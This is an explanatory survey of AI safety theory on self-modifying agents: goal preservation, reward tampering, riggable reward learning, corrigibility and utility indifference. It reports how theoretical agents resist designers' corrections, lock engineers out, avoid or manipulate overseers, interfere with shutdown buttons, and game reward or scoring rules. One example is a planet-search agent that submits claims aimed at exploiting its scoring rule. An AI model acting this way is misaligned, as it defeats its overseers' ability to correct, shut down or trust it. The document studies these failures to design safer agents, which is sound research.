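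Systems can also pursue a score because someone asks them to. In one of Ganesan's tasks, an agent searching for planets was instructed to pursue a score. It planned explicitly around the scoring rule, writing in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits", and then submitted 279 claims of these kinds.

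## Judging the future by the current utility function

A hedonistic agent installs "return 1" as its utility function because it will score later steps by whatever function it installs. The remedy is to have the agent score every future step by its current utility function, even if it will have replaced that function by then. The agent can still rewrite its goal, but it gains nothing by choosing an easier one.

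### The Gödel machine and the drive to preserve goals

According to Everitt and colleagues (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing the Gödel machine. The machine, which he described in 2007, may rewrite even the code that computes its utility, but it must first prove that the rewrite yields strictly higher expected utility according to its *current* utility function. A Gödel machine that played chess could replace its utility function with "return 1" only after proving that the change would win it more chess rewards. Because the change would not win it more, a sound proof system could not produce that proof.

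The machine is protected because it must prove gains under its current utility function. If it had to prove gains in *hedonistic* value instead, the proof requirement would not stop it from installing "return 1" at once, because the argument for Theorem 14 is short, valid and easy to find.

Omohundro reached the same conclusion informally in his 2008 argument for goal preservation. An agent's present goal gives it a reason to keep its later versions working towards that goal. In Hibbard's summary of the argument, the agent will also try to stop other agents from corrupting its utility function.

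To compare two futures, an agent has to score both by the same utility function. If the chess player uses its present function, a future of aimless chess scores badly, however high its score under "return 1". A natural objection is that the player should switch goals if it can work out that its chess goal will bring it 5 and "return 1" will bring it 10. But these numbers come from different functions, so their sizes can't be compared directly. If the designers halved every number in the chess function, an ordinary agent would make exactly the same moves, yet the 5 would become 2.5.

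This reply describes one way to design an agent, which rationality does not require. A designer can also build the hedonistic agent, which adds up the utility that each of its successive functions assigns.

### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard proved a version of Omohundro's claim in 2012. In his model, a policy takes the history so far and returns both the next action and the policy that will act after it. One unchanging utility function scores every future. The policy $\pi^*$ always picks the pair with the highest value and breaks ties in favor of keeping $\pi^*$. Proposition 4 is that $\pi^*$ never replaces itself. Besides the tie-breaking rule, Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor and that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.

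The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, handing over to another policy $\pi'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$. Then $\pi'$ would do strictly better than $\pi^*$ after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation, $\pi^*$ picks the best of all available pairs of action and successor, including the pair that $\pi'$ picks, so $\pi'$ cannot do better.

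Hibbard argues that the result still allows an agent to improve its beliefs by learning from past observations, which is already part of how the agent works. The agent cannot discover better beliefs by forecasting, because its forecasts use the beliefs it already has. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposition and adds that designers may also build changes of utility function into an agent's definition. The agent does not choose those changes, so the proposition does not rule them out.

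Hibbard defends his rule for ties by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement. The Gödel machine similarly requires a strict gain before it rewrites itself. The rule also protects an agent that wrongly believes a disastrous rewrite makes no difference, whereas an agent that broke ties at random might make the rewrite.

### The realistic value function

Everitt and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds however the agent breaks ties. In 2016 they defined the realistic value function:

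$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_{<k}a_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h_{1:k}) + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h_{1:k})\,\right], \qquad V_t^{\text{re},\pi}(h_{<k}) = Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_{<k}\,\pi(h_{<k})).$$

Two time indices appear because the agent decides at step $t$ but imagines what happens at a later step $k$. The utility function keeps the subscript $t$ throughout, so the agent scores every imagined step by its present goal. The policy on the right is $\pi_{k+1}$, the one that the action $a_k$ installs, so the agent forecasts what it will do after it has been changed.

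Repeated substitution gives a sum like the hedonistic one, but with a fixed utility function:

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_{1:k})\right].$$

For the chess player, keeping its goal is still worth 5. If it pairs "return 1" with one last good move and its successor then plays arbitrarily, earning 0.1 per step by the original function, the rewrite is worth

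$$0.5 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.1}{1-0.9} = 1.4.$$

The agent turns it down. Postponing the rewrite by $n$ steps raises its value to $5 - 3.6 \times 0.9^n$, which is about 3.7 after ten steps and never reaches 5. Each step of delay is a gain for this agent, though it was a loss for the hedonistic one, so the best plan is to put the rewrite off forever.

### Why every later policy acts well

Theorem 16 extends this from one tempting rewrite to all of them. It assumes modification independence and an initial policy $\pi_1$ that maximises realistic value under the original function $u_1$. The agent may then install any series of policies $\pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ that its current policy selects. For every step $t$ and every sequence of observations,

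$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})).$$

However the agent has modified itself by step $t$, its next action is as good, judged by the original utility function, as the action its original policy would have taken.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds for the first step, and that if the claim holds for one step, it also holds for the next.

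1. At step 1, the agent follows $\pi_1$, which acts optimally by assumption.
2. Suppose that the policy at step $t$ acts optimally. Its action has two parts, a world action and a successor.
3. Suppose, for contradiction, that the successor would act suboptimally after some observation $e'$. Compare this with taking the same world action but installing $\pi_1$ as the successor.
4. By modification independence, both choices bring the same utility at this step and the same probabilities for the next observation. After $e'$, $\pi_1$ does strictly better than the flawed successor, and after any other observation it does at least as well.
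5. The agent gives $e'$ a probability above zero, so $\pi_1$ is strictly better on average. Installing the flawed successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts step 2. So the successor acts optimally, and the argument starts again at step $t+1$.

Step 4 compares histories that record different modifications. To justify this comparison, Everitt and colleagues first prove that the best attainable value after a history does not depend on which modifications it records. They also check that the agent always has a good successor to choose. In the model where the agent selects policies directly, it picks from a list of names, such as computer programs. No list can name every policy, because a policy is a rule for all possible histories and histories record earlier choices from the list, so there are always more policies than names. But one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

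Hibbard showed that an agent *can* be optimal without ever modifying itself. Theorem 16 shows that *every* optimal realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Designers need the stronger result because they usually cannot choose which of several optimal policies a powerful system will find.

"Harmless" refers to behaviour, so a harmless modification can still change the utility function. The chess player might replace $u$ with $(1+u)/2$, which ranks futures the same way, or install a faster program that picks the same moves. It might even install "return 1" if it knew that its successor would break every tie in favour of good chess.

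The guarantee covers only histories the agent reaches. Suppose the chess player always opens with its queen's pawn. It loses nothing by installing a successor that plays nonsense after any king's pawn opening, because it expects no such games. Everitt and colleagues note that this should never affect what the agent does. But if a hardware fault submitted the wrong opening move, the theorem would not cover the rest of the game.

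They also call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since performance means expected utility under $u_1$, which a realistic agent maximises by definition. The substantive part of Theorem 16 is that the agent's successors keep maximising it.

### The agent that overlooks its own changes

The ignorant agent's value function has the same form, except that the present policy $\pi$ replaces $\pi_{k+1}$. The successor that the agent installs therefore does not affect its forecast. It follows almost immediately that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in which self-modification they make at some step (Theorem 15).

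By this measure, rewriting and not rewriting are both worth 5 to the chess player, although rewriting would actually leave it with 1.4. It has no incentive to adopt an easier goal, but also no incentive to avoid installing one by accident. A Mars rover that plans this way might drive into a rock and wreck its own computer, because it predicts that its current policy will still be in control afterwards.

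| Agent | Value of keeping the chess goal | Value of installing "return 1" | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal, then may care only about survival |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Resists changes by its designers |

As Everitt and colleagues point out, Hibbard's proposition also holds for ignorant agents. These agents regard every modification as a tie, and under his tie rule they stay as they are, which conceals their indifference.

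Everitt and colleagues say that agents designed on the assumption that actions can never affect the agent itself are typically ignorant. But an agent could also model self-modification accurately and still choose its actions using the ignorant value function. This was only a theoretical possibility in 2016, but by 2021 it had become an agent design.

### Two designs in the grid

The 2021 paper on reward tampering carries the remedy over to reinforcement learning, under the name current-reward-function optimisation. Where a standard agent scores each future step $k$ with the reward program in place at that step, the new agent at time $t$ maximises the sum of

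$$R(S_k;\, \Theta_t),$$

in which the program in place *now* scores all of them.

If the program changes, the agent's plans change too. An agent might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and the next hour clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Economists and computer scientists call this behaviour time-inconsistent, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can handle it. A "TI-considering" agent, like the realistic agent, foresees that a changed reward function will change its later actions. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions, even when it knows that the function may change. It deliberately follows the ignorant agent's planning rule. This approach comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

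The two designs behave differently in the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward program wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user. An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it let the user correct it, it would later bring in the diamond, and its present function gives that future $-1$ per step, compared with 2 for bringing in both rocks. It also does not change the settings, because a successor that valued everything would bring in the diamond as well as the rocks, lowering the score to 1.

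The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor flips a setting. It sets off for the rocks, passes the user on the way, and from then on gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. If the goal area has room for all three objects, the outcomes compare as follows:

| Agent | What it gathers | Reward per step by the starting function | Reward per step by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Both rocks and the diamond | 1 | −1 |
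| TI-considering | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | The diamond | −1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function scores even lower on the intended function than the agent that tampers with its own, because protecting a reward function also preserves its flaws.

The TI-ignoring agent does well here partly because of where the user stands. It has no reason to avoid or seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks forever. If the square that flips the diamond setting lay on its shortest route, it would walk over that square. Everitt and colleagues therefore present the choice as a trade-off between a TI-considering agent, which protects its reward function from accidents, and a TI-ignoring agent, which lets the user change its reward function.

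Designers may end up with a TI-considering or TI-ignoring agent without choosing to. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA are naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning may be TI-ignoring. SARSA estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, including anything it does because its goal has changed, whereas Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow.

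### Three assumptions and how they fail

The claim that a TI-considering agent only has an incentive to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions. Together, they correspond to modification independence in the 2016 paper.

The reward function must be **private**, meaning it does not directly affect the state of the world. This condition fails if others can read the function. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step alone, and a trading partner will inspect its code and cooperate only if the agent gives some weight to the partner's interests. If adopting such a goal would earn the agent 0.7 per step by its present function, it has a good reason to change. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of case, in which an agent alters its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

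The reward function must be **uninformative**, meaning that the agent cannot learn about the world from it or from changes to it. Otherwise, the agent may tamper with it to see how people react. For example, a delivery robot might raise its own reward for taking the mountain road to find out whether the road is blocked, since a user who knew it was blocked would quickly lower the reward again. A TI-ignoring agent has no such motive because it plans as if it will never observe later reward functions.

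The reward function must also be **state-based**, meaning that the reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function is then in force. Well-meaning designers could easily break this assumption by adding a penalty for self-modification. In the grid, a function that subtracted points whenever the settings differed from their starting values would give even a TI-ignoring agent a reason to avoid the user, because the user's correction would trigger the penalty.

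The private and state-based assumptions are enough to ensure that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. Everitt and colleagues expect that real systems will often satisfy the assumptions only partly, and recommend judging the consequences case by case.

### What a protected goal costs

The agent that Theorem 16 describes resists correction by the same calculation that makes it refuse "return 1". Suppose the designers find a mistake in the chess player's goal and want to replace it. If the agent expects a utility of 1.4 under the new goal, as measured by the old one, it would give up as much as 3.6 to prevent the change. It would even spend twelve steps earning nothing to lock the engineers out, since $5 \times 0.9^{12}$ is still slightly above 1.4. Unlike an agent that has already installed "return 1", it would give up utility during those steps.

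Any error in the original utility function therefore stays. Everitt and colleagues add that if designers let the utility function change with evidence so that the agent can learn its goal, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop the learning, because it treats each update as a change to a different goal.

The agent may also remove its own exploration routine. Designers often make an agent explore more than it would choose to, for example by having it take a random action now and then. If the chess player makes an arbitrary move one time in twenty, it earns an average of 0.48 per step, and its future is worth 4.8 instead of 5. It therefore estimates that deleting the routine would gain it 0.2. An agent already explores when it expects the information to raise its total utility, so any further exploration will look wasteful to it. But an agent with a mistaken picture of the world may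 see no value in the test that would expose the mistake, and once the routine is gone, the mistake can become permanent.

### Small errors that grow

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens if it only comes close. Their $\epsilon$-optimiser picks actions whose value is at most $\epsilon$ below the best attainable. If such an agent can modify itself, the expected loss in the value of its future, measured at step $t$, can be as large as

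$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The first term grows exponentially with time because of discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a loss of $\epsilon$ at step 1 will tolerate $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$.

A chess player with $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is 2% of the value of its future, could plan to play well for 38 steps and then install a goal that makes it submit illegal moves forever. Measured from the start, this plan loses only $5 \times 0.9^{38}$, or about 0.09, so it is within the tolerance. The agent is worthless by step 39, whereas an equally imprecise agent that could not rewrite itself would choose again at that step and keep its loss within 0.1.

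The bound also limits only the average loss. The same player could accept a successor that fails on the second move whenever its opponent makes a rare opening move. If the chance of such an opening is 2%, the expected loss is again about 0.09.

Other imperfections do less harm than imperfect optimisation. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor, the most it can lose does not grow with time and is no larger than without self-modification. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 for any history and $\gamma$ is 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2. Such an agent passes on its slightly wrong utility function unchanged, as we would expect from Theorem 16, whereas an imperfect optimiser can pass on a worse one.

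These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline this way. How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later steps, the total loss is only $\epsilon$ and there is no problem. If they added the discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, they will care a great deal about what happens at step 39. A lower discount factor makes the decline faster.

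Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent aware of its own imprecision would avoid rewriting itself, but they point out that its reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors. Their model also includes nobody who could repair the agent, and they see their result as a further argument for research into systems that people can correct.

### Improvements that damage later learning

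Everitt's realistic agent considers the whole future before accepting a change. A more practical system might accept any change that improves its score on the data it has. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that modify themselves whenever they can prove an immediate gain in utility. This resembles the Gödel machine's rule, but without considering the long term. The paper describes a "utility–learning tension" in which a change can raise the agent's utility on limited evidence while weakening the conditions it needs to learn.

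One of its examples is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. It raises the degree by one whenever that improves its utility. Each step fits the data at least as well as the last, because the more flexible polynomials include the simpler ones. But a polynomial of degree $d$ can fit any labelling of some set of $d+1$ points, including random noise. If the degree keeps rising, a perfect fit soon stops being evidence of how well the learner will do on new points.

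The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a family of rules can produce every possible labelling. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its own modifications has a finite VC dimension. Keeping each stage simple is not enough, because infinitely many simple families can together fit anything.

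One proposal sets two conditions, called gates, for accepting a change. The first caps the flexibility of everything the agent can reach. The second requires the error on separate validation data to fall by at least $2\epsilon_V + \tau$, where $\epsilon_V$ is the largest gap to expect between measured and true error. The old rule may look worse than it is by $\epsilon_V$ and the new one better by the same amount, so an apparent gain of $2\epsilon_V$ could be luck. With high probability, then, each accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. If $\tau$ is two percentage points, an agent that starts with 30% error and whose best reachable rule has 10% error can make at most ten changes.

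The theorem about the limit of learning holds under its assumptions, most importantly that examples come independently from one fixed source. The evidence that agents will cross the limit is weaker. Wang and colleagues show that an agent would keep increasing its flexibility without end, but they assume a utility function that directly rewards flexibility. An agent that loses the general guarantee may also still learn a particular task well.

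The gates must also withstand the agent's own edits. If the agent can edit the rule that approves its edits, it may have a reason to loosen that rule, and a second rule to protect the first would also need protection. Wang and colleagues say they do not solve this regress. They suggest enforcing the gates from outside the agent, making them unchangeable, or requiring every edit to them to preserve the same cap.

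A realistic agent with perfect foresight would avoid changes that stopped it from learning to play better chess, because they would lower its utility as judged by its present goal. It has no such reason to protect its ability to learn a *different* goal. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe how that ability could disappear without open resistance. If a system learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and the corrections tend to lower its utility, it may gradually give them less weight. It still accepts corrections and performs well, but the corrections affect its behavior less and less. The paper therefore proposes regular tests in which people apply a fixed set of corrections and measure how much the system changes.

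Its own experiment gives this only slight support. The researchers trained a small classifier either up to a fixed limit or well beyond it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The same corrective training then improved accuracy on unseen correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the version stopped at the limit and 0.44 in the version trained beyond it. That difference is far smaller than the spread between runs, which was more than 0.3 points for each version. The classifier also never chose to modify itself, since the researchers set how long it trained. The experiment therefore tests whether extra optimisation can make a system harder to correct, not whether an agent would seek that outcome.

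## Agents that must learn or accept a new goal

Designers often can't write down the goal they want an agent to have, so they build one that learns it from people's answers, demonstrations or corrections. A realistic agent is poorly suited to this because it judges each lesson by its current goal, which gives it a reason to stop the learning. Designers can instead let the agent score each future by the goal it will have learned by then. Such an agent is willing to learn, but it scores highest if it learns a goal that is easy to satisfy. It therefore has an incentive to steer its lessons toward an easy goal, just as a hedonistic agent has an incentive to rewrite its goal into an easy one.

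### Cake or death

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) illustrates both problems using an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, a dilemma from an Eddie Izzard sketch. The agent gives each goal a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death adds 1 to the matching utility function. Before acting, it can ask which goal is right.

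If the agent judges its later actions by its present, divided values, it won't ask. Without asking, it causes three deaths, which it values at $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one, worth 0.5 by its present values, or to hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, which is less than 1.5.

The agent becomes willing to ask if it scores each outcome by the values it will hold after the answer. It would then get 1 from one cake or 3 from three deaths, depending on the answer, so asking is worth 2 on average. But if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, and still predicted "cake", asking would be worth 3, and the agent would sacrifice up to 1.5 to get the answer.

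Armstrong's first remedy is "conservation of expected ethics", which says that no action may change the probability the agent expects to end up assigning to each goal. An answer can still move a goal's probability from 0.5 to 1, as long as the agent thought a move to 0 equally likely. This rules out the trick with the predictable answer, but it doesn't stop the agent from avoiding some useful information. Suppose the agent will soon find out which product is easy to make, and a reliable source offers to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one". Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. Yet the agent's expected utility would fall from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not listen. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy".

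### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these conditions into a general theory. In their model, each run lasts a fixed number of steps. After a complete history $h$, the learning process gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$ of being the right one, and $R(h)$ is the total that $R$ assigns to the whole history. The agent maximises the expected value of

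$$\sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

The history appears twice because it determines both what the agent has achieved and which reward function scores the achievement. As in the hedonistic sum, the agent can raise its total either by achieving more or by changing which reward function is used.

Learning is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on the environment, $\mu$, which the agent cannot choose. Formally, there must be some rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ for which

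$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions can then affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which reward function is right in that environment.

A learning process is **unriggable** if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and **riggable** if it can. For example, if two reward functions are equally likely, their average gives each history half of its total reward under the first function plus half of its total reward under the second.

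Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the child gets 10 under the banker's reward function, $R_B$, and 1 under the doctor's, $R_D$. The kind of learning depends on what the child believes about the parents:

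| The child's belief | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since both would reveal the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents disagree, but the odds stay even |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career |

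An environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" shows why the middle case is influenceable. If learning were uninfluenceable, the banker's reward function would have one fixed probability there. But that probability must be 1 if the child hears "banker" from the mother and becomes certain of banking, and 0 if the child hears "doctor" from the father and becomes certain of medicine.

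Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and the designers intend to reward it for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

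Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. This is only partly reassuring, because constructing the counterpart can require strange goals. In the example of the independent parents, it makes $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ the right reward function wherever both parents would say "banker". The chess agent also has an uninfluenceable counterpart that makes the same swap. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can't choose its goal, but its designers still have to make the goal depend on the right facts.

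### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might learn. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now costs 1 under both reward functions:

| Action | Total under the banker's function | Total under the doctor's function | Function the child then adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
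| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both columns. But the child compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor, so it asks the mother. It accepts a guaranteed loss under each goal to end up with the easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss if it acts optimally. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if its candidate reward functions can be relabelled, by a rule that preserves averages, so that the optimal policy accepts a guaranteed loss. One such relabelling subtracts 1 from both functions whenever the child asks the mother. An agent with a riggable process may therefore never face such a choice, but a small change to its candidate reward functions could create one.

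### Treating the goal as a hidden fact

Direct learning is one way to make learning uninfluenceable. The agent treats the reward function its designers intended as a fixed fact that it cannot observe, and treats people's instructions and corrections as evidence about it. Changing that evidence doesn't change the intended reward function.

In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy has a reason to seek it out, unlike a standard agent. It visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. It would disregard an untrustworthy source of corrections if the grid had one.

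Under assumptions similar to the three behind current-reward-function optimisation, the agent's only reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended goal. This incentive is usually welcome, but it doesn't limit how the agent gets its information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

The weak point is the rule that connects the evidence to the goal. Suppose the agent initially considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be the goal. Its designers have told it that the user is nine times as likely to make the correction if the goal is diamonds. By Bayes' rule, the correction raises the probability of diamonds to 90%. If the designers' rule instead makes the correction equally likely either way, the probability stays at 50%. The agent can't discover that the rule is wrong, because it never observes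 the intended goal or the rewards that follow from it.

Designers could assume that users act roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. But users may not act this way if the agent has deceived or threatened them, so the agent could misread evidence it has corrupted. The design also assumes a single fixed goal, although people's preferences change.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a deliberately simple example to argue that uncertainty about the goal does not make an agent accept correction. Programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and to learn what satisfies them. They expect to stop any alarming behaviour by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent does want to learn, for instance, whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it resists when the programmers try to switch it off to stop it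 drugging people, because their mistake was the instruction to maximise satisfaction, and the agent has no uncertainty about that instruction.

### Asking what the agent would have learned

In counterfactual learning, designers fix a safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, and the agent pursues whatever reward function it *would* have learned by following that policy. This avoids the need for a rule about how people's behaviour reflects their goals. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the message itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise the reward that people would have written there had they never switched it on.

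This method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For each environment, the designers' rule averages over the histories that the safe policy would produce:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right, so nothing it does can change the result.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues suppose that the safe policy walks to the user and stays there, and that the agent has learned from exploration how the user corrects the settings. The agent predicts that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it pursues diamonds. This result depends on the choice of safe policy, because if that policy stood still, the user would never make the correction and the agent would go on collecting rocks.

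Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a small grid version of the parent example. The agent can step up to a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, or down to a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and every step costs 0.1. The father stands one square away and the mother two. If the agent asks neither, it gives each career a probability of one half. The safe policy walks to the mother, so the experiment counts her answer as the correct goal. The researchers trained a standard agent and a counterfactual agent by Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs about the parents:

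| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its reward under the correct goal | The counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
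| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to hear her say it before it can count the money at full value. The trip wastes 0.4. In the row below, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them in order to keep counting the money at half of what it would be worth to a banker. By its own measure it earns 4.9. The counterfactual agent acts on the predicted answer in both cases. These results illustrate the theory in a world small enough to work out by hand, so they are weak evidence of how hard the method would be to use elsewhere.

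A counterfactual agent still has a reason to seek information about what would have happened under the safe policy, and again nothing guarantees that it will do so considerately. It also has to predict events that never happened, which Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do if people update the reward function in a stable way that is the same in the real and imagined cases.

Its weakness is that it may ignore a real correction. Suppose the agent breaks a vase, and the user responds by adding a penalty for breakages. Under the safe policy, the vase would have survived and the user would not have added the penalty, so the agent may continue to act as if there were none. A direct learning agent can also ignore a correction, but only if it judges the correction uninformative.

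Both designs can take a lot of computation, but they let an agent prepare for several goals it might turn out to have, which may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the TI-ignoring rule, so that the agent plans as if nobody will replace its learning process and therefore has no reason to prevent a replacement. If the learning went wrong, people could substitute a process that returns the current reward function.

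Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will "almost certainly be riggable" if humans can modify it while it runs. Designers would therefore have to settle much of the process in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". If they expect to make mistakes, they also need an agent that accepts changes they did not foresee.

### Making the agent indifferent

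The realistic chess player would give up as much as 3.6 units of utility to stop its designers from replacing its goal. Utility indifference removes this motive by adding 3.6 to the utility of every future in which they replace the goal.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, defines the adjustment for any event $X$ that may or may not occur. Let $u$ be the agent's original utility function. Among worlds with the same history up to $X$, let $U_1$ be the average utility if $X$ happens and $U_0$ the average if it doesn't. The new function $v$ leaves the worlds without $X$ as they are and scores a world $\omega$ with $X$ as

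$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U_1 + U_0.$$

The average of $v$ over the worlds with $X$ is $U_1 - U_1 + U_0 = U_0$, which is also its average over the worlds without $X$. For the chess player, both averages are 5. If it expects a replacement with probability $p$, its future is worth $5p + 5(1-p) = 5$ whatever $p$ is, so it would waste any effort it spent on changing $p$.

Armstrong imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. Ordinarily, the AI would have to disarm the person before it did anything else. An AI that is indifferent to the explosion has no reason to do this, since leaving the detonator alone is simpler. This works even if the designers don't understand the rest of the AI's goal.

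*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes three aims of indifference methods. The first is to let a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to make the event more or less likely. The second is to make an agent behave as if some event could never happen. The third is to switch an agent from one reward function to another while having it act beforehand as if it did not expect the change. A planned correction of the chess player's goal would need this third kind of method.

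Soares and colleagues show why the compensation has to be exact. In their model, an agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's utility depends on its normal goal. If they do, the agent gets a fixed utility for shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces its utility by 1 if nobody presses the button.

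| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With these numbers, the agent interferes to prevent a button press if the payoff is below 7.75 and to cause one if it is above 10.25. As the agent loses less by interfering, the safe range shrinks towards exactly 10. Soares and colleagues prove a general result for both failures. A payoff that is too high may be more dangerous than one that is too low, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

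They also reject the simpler idea of penalising deception and interference, because an agent that still stands to gain from keeping its goal would look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. They prefer a design that gives the agent no reason to look.

Indifference gives the agent no reason to help with its own correction. Soares and colleagues want an agent to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and to build only successors that also obey shutdown commands. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also calls for an AI that wants to preserve the switch between its two goals, even if it can modify itself. But the chess player's future is worth 5 whether or not the switch works, so it would not use any resources to repair the switch.

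When the designers calculate the compensation also matters. The scheme in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* compensates the agent for what it would expect to gain from the moment it reaches a state with a shutdown button, and can leave the agent with a reason to get rid of the button. The paper suggests instead compensating the agent for what it would have expected to gain if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

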